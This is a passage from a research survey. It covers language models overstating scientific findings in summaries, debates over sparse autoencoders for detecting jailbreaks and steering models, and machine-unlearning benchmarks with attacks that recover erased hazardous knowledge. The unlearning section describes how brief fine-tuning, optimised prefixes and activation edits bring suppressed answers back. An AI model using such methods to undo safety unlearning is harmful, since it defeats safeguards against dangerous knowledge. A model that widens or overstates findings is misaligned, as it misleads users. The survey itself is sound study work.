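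Larger models did not solve the problem. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The full GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, was slightly worse than the nano version, at 44.3%. News articles written by people about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but the comparison between people and models isn't controlled, because the journalists had other goals and more context.

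Models may also rewrite text that a model has already rewritten. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Nearly all of the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but the change to radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five.

Nobody has established why models widen findings. Both research teams suspect preference training, since the people who rate answers may favour confident ones. In the study by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave generic statements high ratings, which may help explain why such statements are common in summaries. Belem's team tested whether models strengthen the claims they rate as true and found no meaningful correlation.

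### Abstracts that have already lost their caution

A summary can match an abstract exactly and still make a stronger claim than the full paper. Models often can't read the full text because of paywalls, so *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines how strongly different parts of a paper state its main result. Thelwall gave about 34,000 articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, and had it rate, from 1 to 10, the strength of the claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. He compared only the roughly 14,000 articles that received a score for all three sections.

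In six of the journals, including one on electronics, the discussion had the lowest ratings. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar ratings. The study shows that abstracts can give a stronger impression than discussions, but it used only one model and articles from one publisher. Because the model had the full article each time, the study does not test whether a model that sees only the abstract writes an overconfident summary.

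Abstracts in machine learning have also become less tentative. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared papers from four leading conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Ten hedging words, such as "may", "could" and "suggest", became 22.8% less frequent, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" hardly changed (from 9.29 to 9.25). With an average abstract of 177 words, hedging words fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four.

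Jang and colleagues write that this pattern is "consistent with" language models removing caution from abstracts, and limit the claim to these conferences. They argue that if the field's norms had changed, assertive words should have become more common too. That argument is fairly weak, because authors could have hedged less without using more assertive words. They also compare periods rather than papers written with and without a language model. Thelwall cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which hedging in the journal *Science* declined between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *SciZoom* is less careful in its introduction than in its results section, and presents the figures as evidence that writing with language models "produces more confident yet homogenized scientific prose".

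Fewer hedging words don't necessarily mean broader claims. For example, "Doubt training did not reduce false answers in a one-billion-parameter model" contains none of the ten words, but the claim is still limited to a model of that size.

In *SciZoom*, five models also wrote abstracts and one-sentence summaries of the same papers, which the researchers compared using a classifier. The summary contradicted the abstract in at most 0.4% of cases, and the abstract implied the summary in at least 89%. Models therefore rarely reverse a finding, even when they shorten it to one sentence. But losing a condition is a much subtler error and need not create a contradiction. "Doubt training is ineffective" does not contradict "doubt training did not beat the baseline on these tasks", since both could be true.

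### Research reports by systems from 2026

People increasingly ask for a report on a whole topic, which a system writes after searching the web. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven such systems, including some of the newest models. They extracted the main conclusions from each report, had one program search the cited documents for support and another search them for exceptions and counter-evidence, and scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. They regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. These are the results on the largest of their four sets of questions:

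| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% |
| QUEST | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% |

Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "scope expansion" for one of the recurring faults, in which a report states a result from one experimental setup as a general conclusion. For example, some transformer-based image models do well with less computation in particular comparisons, but one report concluded that such models are much more efficient in general and need far fewer parameters. In fact, they often have at least as many parameters as their rivals.

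The exact percentages depend on an automated judge. A person who scored 73 of the conclusions gave at least a 3 to 62% of those the judge had scored at 3 or more. Some flagged conclusions may therefore be acceptable, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 27% and 93%.

GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, shorter than most abstracts. If a paper on doubt training mentions its three learning rates only in an appendix, a system working from such excerpts can't report them.

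Reports also dropped more qualifications when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising, because that wording prompts the system to choose one. A newcomer who asks whether doubt training or ordinary fine-tuning is better is asking this kind of question.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

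| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Instructions only | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents only | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Both | 12.1% | 25.1% |

The combination removed more than half of the misleading conclusions without shortening the reports. Instructions alone helped Luna only a little, probably because a model can't restore a condition it was never given.

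Belem and colleagues tested single sentences with three instructions added to the prompt: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and preserve the certainty. Together, the instructions reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%, and of altered news versions from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty corrected the average shift much better than it corrected individual sentences. Increases and decreases in certainty became roughly equally common, but about 40% of the sentences still changed.

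Lowering a language model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, might help preserve a paper's conditions but make its claims sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended a temperature of 0 because it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7. Belem's team found that a temperature of 0 altered certainty more often than their usual setting of 1, mostly by increasing it. Both results may be right, since the first is about scope and the second is about certainty, and the teams tested different models.

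Peters and Chin-Yee also recommended Claude for summarising research, based on how Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed. In the 2026 test of research reports, both Claude models produced misleading conclusions about twice as often as the two GPT-5.6 models. This does not refute the earlier result, because writing a report from many sources is a different task from summarising one abstract. However, the earlier recommendation is a poor guide to later Claude models.

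## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that they do not work

After 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became one of the most popular tools for studying the inside of language models. In early 2025, several teams reported that simpler methods did better at particular tasks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to other research. These negative results depended on many conditions, and other researchers have since got much better results by changing some of them. But SAEs still haven't beaten prompting, the simplest way to steer a model.

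### How an SAE works

As a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list usually has to do with many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

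z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of activations, and z gives the strength of every feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder then uses the remaining features to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between them. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an SAE can reconstruct some activations with an error of 1.0 using 20 features, or with an error of 2.0 using five, each at strength 1. The totals are 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0 and 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so training favours the five features even though the reconstruction is worse. The formula does not reward features for being understandable or useful.

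Training also doesn't label the features, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and write a label. Nearly all the studies below used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope's features.

Researchers hoped to use SAEs in several ways, and an SAE could succeed at one and fail at the rest. The most ambitious hope was to build a complete dictionary of a model's concepts, which people could search for dangerous ones. Others hoped to detect a concept by checking whether its feature was active, to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, or to steer a model by turning a feature up. In 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its chatbot worked the bridge into its answers.

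### Detecting harmful requests

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described trying to find a practical use for SAEs. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The team trained some probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B and others on one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

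The training set for the probes had 4,046 prompts, including four kinds of jailbreak. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including two kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts combined harmful-looking text with an innocent instruction, such as putting the text in capitals, so that a probe couldn't rely on alarming words.

On the test prompts, the ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes using five or more SAE features came close to the linear probe but did not match it. The team suspected that the SAEs had missed features specific to chat because their training data did not include chatbot conversations. Further training on conversations helped but did not close the gap.

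Two details of the design limit what this result shows. The baseline was already at 0.999, so an SAE had almost no room to beat it. The team had also used SAE features to clean the training data. One feature responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probes might have learned to treat questions as harmless and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning slightly favours the linear probes, though they think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

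In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested far more tasks. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each question, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, trying ten settings of each kind. They picked the classifier that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the choices.

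With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. The team then compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe was no better when the team had deliberately mislabeled some training examples. It was often worse on eight tasks in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts, such as by being in another language.

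This design measures how much SAEs add to a good set of existing tools. An SAE could represent a concept well and still add nothing if a linear probe had already found that concept. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran the experiments on the layer where the baselines did best, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs if their features were clearer in another layer. They write that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks".

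Bricken and colleagues found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni's team later tested this approach against a stronger baseline, a probe on raw activations that could also draw on the whole prompt, and found that it did not consistently beat the probe.

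### Why the DeepMind team changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave more weight to the overall pattern. Other teams had reported failures at probing, steering and unlearning, and most successes came from fairly niche or contrived settings. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. They also wrote that they did not consider SAEs useless, and that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

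Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, gave similar reasons in the discussion of the post. He added that SAEs had shown many defects, such as missing features and features that often fail to activate when their concept is present. He admitted that it was awkward to announce a change of mind together with research that was only one of the reasons for it.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiment had not really tested SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE were perfect, splitting a model's activations into understandable concepts and leaving nothing out, a probe that used a few of its features might generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. Poor generalisation therefore doesn't show that an SAE is imperfect. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A negative result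 would count against interpretability methods in general for this task, and he saw little reason to have expected them to help with it.

Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He also thought the size of the gap showed that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor. Smith and colleagues partly conceded Marks's point in the post itself, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

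Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. Someone who needs to catch harmful requests should accept Nanda's argument and use a linear probe. Someone who wants to know whether SAEs divide activations into the right concepts can't tell from this experiment because, as with any failed prediction, one of the other assumptions may be wrong instead.

Marks thought it would be fairer to have a person read the features' labels and remove the irrelevant features from the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly, using OpenAI's o1 instead of a person. The model ranked eight features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top one raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but all eight seemed necessary on the third. This gives Marks's suggestion some support, though three tasks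 are too few to settle it.

### Steering and the AxBench result

The best-known negative result on steering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025). Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. The benchmark tests how well a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers and how well the method can detect that concept in text. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

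For each concept, the model followed ten ordinary instructions while the method steered it. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model babble about the Golden Gate Bridge. These are the average results for some of the methods:

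| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model to do it) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

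Difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. It takes the average activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the result to the model's activations.

The paper's subtitle is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Prompting and difference in means did outperform SAEs, but SAEs steered better than linear probes and three other methods that edit activations. The abstract's claim that SAEs are "not competitive" at detection also depends on how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing it by its label gave an AUROC of 0.695. Picking whichever feature best separated the training examples raised this to 0.917 with the same SAEs, which is still slightly below the linear probe and about the same as a classifier that only counts words (0.914).

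Choosing features with examples did not improve steering. But Wu and colleagues warn that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas, and that the labels are at least partly responsible for the SAEs' poor performance. They therefore tested the labels and the rule for choosing features as well as the SAE.

### Choosing different features

In May 2025, four months after AxBench, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that many of the features were unsuitable for steering. A feature that responds to a concept in the input need not produce that concept in the output. Amplifying a feature that responds to the word "primary" eventually made the model repeat "school" over and over, while amplifying a feature associated with hair made it write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

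To tell the two kinds apart in advance, they turn a feature up strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then check whether words associated with the feature have become more likely to come next. The resulting output score takes one run of the model and no labeled examples. Arad and colleagues discarded the AxBench features with low output scores and steered Gemma 2 9B with the rest:

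| Steering with SAEs | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, according to Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from selecting features, but part of it appeared when they reran the benchmark, before they had discarded any features. Compared with that rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31, where most of the gain came from the rerun. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they may have drawn different instructions, or because the language model's ratings may be unstable. Whatever the cause, the same SAEs scored nearly three times as high at layer 31 when another team tested them, so small differences between methods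 on this benchmark deserve little trust.

The selection also changes what the score measures. Suppose an SAE has features for 100 concepts, and steers well towards 30 of them, scoring 0.55, and badly towards the other 70, scoring 0.18. The average is 0.29. Discarding the 70 raises the average to 0.55, although no feature steers any better. Wu and colleagues had estimated how well an SAE would steer towards a concept from a fixed list. Arad and colleagues estimated how well it would steer towards the concepts that passed their filter, but compared the result with other methods' published scores on the whole list. Some of those methods might also have scored higher if tested only on the concepts that passed.

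The filter is still useful in practice. It needs no labeled examples, so someone could use it to find which concepts an SAE is likely to steer towards, and use another method for the rest.

### Choosing different labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also replaced the labels. They took posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they looked for a tag where the feature was active on posts with the tag and inactive on posts without it. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

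With these features and labels, steering scores on several forums were about as high as the LoRA result from AxBench, but still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tested prompting on the same tags, so their comparison with it is fairer than the one in Arad's study. Prompting also scored higher than it had on AxBench, possibly because "baseball" is a simpler request than a typical Neuronpedia label such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". The LoRA score, however, came from the original AxBench concepts. If LoRA would also do better on simpler labels, then SAEs haven't actually matched it.

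The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly disappeared on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining difference must come from following the instruction and writing fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product, but it can still show researchers what a feature does.

Jørgensen and Hansen misstate the conditions of the earlier failure when they explain it. They write that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, whereas they themselves chose a strength for each feature. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept and method, from 14 options, so a single shared strength can't explain the AxBench result. The two teams did tune differently. Wu's team used five instructions per concept to choose the strength, while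 Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 at a time, from a set of 20.

Their own checks give better evidence about the cause. When they steered with 100 random features and used the Neuronpedia labels, the results were close to Wu's. Features their method selected did better than random ones even with the old labels, so the choice of features and the choice of labels both seem to matter. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, and the number of features the SAE used at once also mattered little.

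| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 500 from each layer | The same, minus those with low output scores | The 50 best matches |
| Labels | Written by language models | The same | Tags written by forum users |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Prompting tested on the same concepts? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did prompting win? | Yes | Yes, using Wu's scores | Yes |

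In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) introduced another way to select features. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and the usual statistical rankings pick some of these and miss others. Liu and colleagues also select features that resemble the top-ranked ones. They tested this on three tasks, including making text less toxic, with two older and smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The best of their SAE methods beat two ways of steering without SAEs in five of the six combinations of model and task, and came within 0.3 points in the sixth. On the toxicity task with Llama, it succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the better method without SAEs.

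Picking the best of four SAE methods gives SAEs some advantage in that comparison, and Liu and colleagues did not include prompting. But their results contradict the broad claim that SAEs steer worse than simple ways of editing activations.

### Negative evidence that still stands

Prompting did best in every steering study above that included it. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this baseline can seem unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. The objection has some merit if the aim is to understand a model's activations, but someone who just wants a poem about baseball has no reason to care why prompting works better.

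SAEs are also at a disadvantage when the concept is known in advance, because they take a lot of computation to train before anybody can use them. Wu and colleagues trained their alternatives on 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. One of those alternatives, difference in means, beat SAEs at both detection and steering.

The hope that SAEs would provide a complete dictionary of a model's concepts has fared worst. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If SAEs reliably recovered one true list of concepts, they should learn the same features. An SAE's reconstruction also loses information that better labels can't restore. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, the AUROC for unfamiliar harmful prompts fell by 0.048.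 After they trained the SAE further on conversations, the drop was 0.039.

How much this matters depends on what people wanted from SAEs. Marks had always treated them as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. He thought that even vague, approximate interpretability should be useful if interpretability is useful at all. He agreed that people who had expected a complete and accurate dictionary had good reason to change their minds.

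### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative and positive results concern different kinds of task. In AxBench and in Kantamneni's study, the researchers named a concept and then tried to detect it or steer towards it, and SAEs did poorly. In the successful studies, the researchers didn't know in advance which concepts they were looking for. One team used SAEs to learn what makes people click on headlines, and another to learn which concepts a language model uses when it adds numbers or completes a poem. A linear probe can't do this alone, because somebody has to decide what it should detect.

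Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs should do worse on known concepts. An SAE's reconstruction gives a classifier less information than the original activations do. This can't be the whole explanation, because discarding information sometimes helps a classifier ignore accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues had hoped for this effect when they designed their experiment.

Other results do not fit the distinction. SAEs did fairly well in the steering studies by Arad and by Liu and their colleagues, which involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that there are more and more such results, and do not claim that SAEs have no potential with known concepts. Marks's favourite application also starts from a known concept. A classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies may rely on their gender. He and his colleagues used SAE features to remove this influence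 without the gender-labelled examples that a linear probe would have needed. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on a harder problem.

The evidence that SAEs are especially good at discovery is also less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features could expose faults in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams had to find a hidden problem in a model, and searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. A participant in the DeepMind discussion wrote that it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't look inside the model. These objections are from 2025, before Peng's paper appeared at a conference, but they still apply. Some of the successes in discovery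 may also shrink if they are compared with strong baselines, as those in probing and steering were.

The distinction still helps show what the failures covered. An SAE feature led Smith and colleagues to the fault in their data when they were not looking for question marks, and they doubted they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. A claim that SAEs don't work leaves out this kind of use if it is based only on AxBench and Kantamneni's study.

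### How the verdict spread

None of the researchers discussed here wrote that SAEs simply don't work. The conditions disappeared in steps, some of them within a single paper. The subtitle of AxBench, from January 2025, leaves out the labels and the Gemma models, both of which the paper discusses. In March 2025, the DeepMind team explained why it was moving away from SAEs and explicitly said it was not giving up on them.

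By 2026, the retellings were simpler. Peng and colleagues write that two papers, AxBench and Kantamneni's, led to pessimism about SAEs, and that the DeepMind team moved away from them "in response to this research". This leaves out the team's own experiment, the defects found in SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes. The team had also said that no single negative result was a strong reason to change course. Peng and colleagues also write that SAE classifiers did not outperform ordinary ones in any of Kantamneni's settings. That is true of the averages, but SAE classifiers occasionally did better on individual datasets.

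In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen described the optimism about SAEs as having faded. Their own subtitle overcorrects: "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". Prompting is the simplest baseline they tested, and it won. Someone who reads only the titles from 2025 and 2026 would think that the researchers disagree about whether SAEs can steer a model, when they mostly disagree about which features to use. (Newcomers also meet the negative verdict as career advice, which a later section discusses.)

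As of late 2026, the evidence supports a different conclusion for each task. Nearly all of it comes from small models released in 2024 or earlier, so these conclusions may not hold for current models.

| Task | Verdict | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all of a model's concepts | Current SAEs don't do this. | SAEs lose information and can learn different features from the same data. |
| Detecting a known concept | Linear probes usually do better. | Labeled examples are available; most tests used Gemma 2 9B. |
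| Steering towards a known concept | Prompting does better. SAEs can beat some other ways of editing activations. | Results depend heavily on the choice of features and labels. |
| Removing a known concept without labeled examples | Unsettled | In the main example, deleting words also worked. |
| Discovering unexpected concepts | Promising | Simpler methods have matched some of the successes. |

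## What tests of machine unlearning found

The case against machine unlearning came from attacks, unlike the case against sparse autoencoders, which came mostly from comparisons with simpler methods. One team changes a model so that it stops answering questions on some topic, and another team gets the answers back, in one case by training the model on five more texts. People usually conclude that unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. Whether hiding knowledge counts as a failure depends on the aim of the unlearning, and people use the term for at least three different aims.

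### Three aims with one name

Research on machine unlearning began with privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on the data may still reveal it. *Exact unlearning* would produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard. A developer can always achieve it by retraining from scratch without the data, but doing this for every request would be too expensive with a large language model.

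*Approximate unlearning* is a substitute for retraining a model without the data, and it takes less computation. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an efficient update after which the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data.

Other researchers want to *suppress a topic*, so that a model can't help anyone with something dangerous or private. Matching a retrained model may not be enough for this, because a model never trained on a dangerous text might still be able to produce its contents from what it learned in ordinary textbooks. Matching may also be unnecessary, because a developer could suppress the topic without exact unlearning if no user could get at the knowledge left in the model.

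*K-Bench* (2026) separates unlearning methods that update a model's parameters from those that leave the parameters unchanged and alter the prompt, the activations or the output while the model runs. Łucki and colleagues excluded ECO, a method that filters prompts, because it leaves the knowledge in the parameters, although ECO had outperformed the main method they tested. A test of only what users can obtain from the model would have had to include ECO.

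### Two benchmarks and one method

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A team fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget two, ten or twenty of the authors. The pairs about those authors are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. Because a model could not have learned about the invented authors elsewhere, the team can fine-tune a second model on the retain set alone and check how closely the unlearned model resembles it.

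*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures how well unlearning methods suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous topics. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry test knowledge that is close to dangerous but leave out the most sensitive parts. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. A good unlearning method should bring a model's score close to 25% without lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

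RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which comes from the same team, is one of the most widely tested methods. It changes the parameters in a few layers to make this quantity small:

‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here f is a text from the forget set, r is a text from the retain set, and h and h₀ are the activations at a chosen layer in the model being changed and in the original model. The first term is small when the activations for f are close to c·u, a vector with a fixed random direction and a chosen size, which is meaningless to the later layers. The second term is small when the activations for r stay close to those in the original model.

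The setting α balances the two parts, as λ does in a sparse autoencoder. Suppose the parts start at 100 and 0, and a change to the parameters would make them 10 and 0.5. With α at 100, the change would lower the total from 100 to 60, so training favours it. With α at 1,000, the change would raise the total to 510, so training avoids it.

Neither part of the RMU loss measures whether the parameters still contain the forgotten facts. Training can make the total loss small by scrambling the activations whenever the topic comes up, and RMU models tend to produce gibberish when asked about it.

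### What the tests assume

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further and then asks the questions again. This requires access to either the model's parameters or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers. In an extraction test, the tester tries to get the answers without any training. Some extraction tests need only prompts, while others need the parameters to search for effective wording automatically or edit the activations.

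If the score recovers, researchers take this as evidence that the knowledge was still there, but this is sound only if the test did not supply the knowledge. According to Łucki and colleagues, the original work on RMU had already reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set undid the unlearning. Because the forget set contains the knowledge, the model might have relearned it. The later studies therefore used very few texts, or texts that did not contain the answers.

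### Brief training brings scores back

Łucki and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, using the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They compared it with NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains a model to be less likely to give the answers in the forget set, and with DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse dangerous questions. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of the questions correctly.

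| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing selected directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing selected parameters | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
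| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

With RMU, training on five texts from the forget set recovered 32.5 of the 34.5 percentage points that unlearning had removed, although five texts can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions. Training on ten texts from the retain set worked almost as well, even though these were about general biology and should not have contained the answers. Training on 1,000 retain-set texts fully restored the scores for all three methods.

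NPO resisted the attacks better. It scored lower than refusal training after each attack, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning". However, NPO lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by one point.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that could use much more training data without giving away the answers. They collected facts that were as independent of one another as possible, such as the years of twentieth-century events, since knowing when one event happened shouldn't help a model date another. They applied unlearning to all the facts, then trained the model on four-fifths of them (628) and tested it on the rest (157).

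They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

For facts the model had learned during its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates rose to a high level after further training.

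An 88% recovery rate overstates how much of the lost accuracy came back, because it includes questions a model could get right by guessing. Suppose the original model gets 70% of the questions right. The unlearned model then gets about 62%, but a model that had lost everything would still get 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. Measured from the level of guessing, the unlearned model has recovered about 81% of the original accuracy, which is still a large share.

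Hu and colleagues unlearned the WMDP material from two models, including Zephyr-7B, and then trained them on general paragraphs based on public articles. They first checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. To test the models, they removed the multiple-choice options from 70 questions and had GPT-4 rate the free-text answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, and rose to 6.2 after training on the public paragraphs.

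Such ratings don't establish that the answers are correct. Łucki and colleagues used optimised text to restore an RMU model's ability to converse. Its multiple-choice score had improved, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. A restored score, a restored ability to write on the topic and restored correct knowledge are three different findings.

Hu and colleagues also tried to explain why training on loosely related texts can bring back forgotten material. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", made it forget the lists, and trained it again on parts of them that stopped at "Anthony". After enough retraining, the model always produced the pair again if it had appeared seven times in the original data, but never if it had appeared once. Strong associations can therefore bring back forgotten material, but they can't explain why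 Deeb and Roger's independent facts came back. There, the retraining probably reversed something that unlearning had done to all the facts at once.

### Extraction without further training

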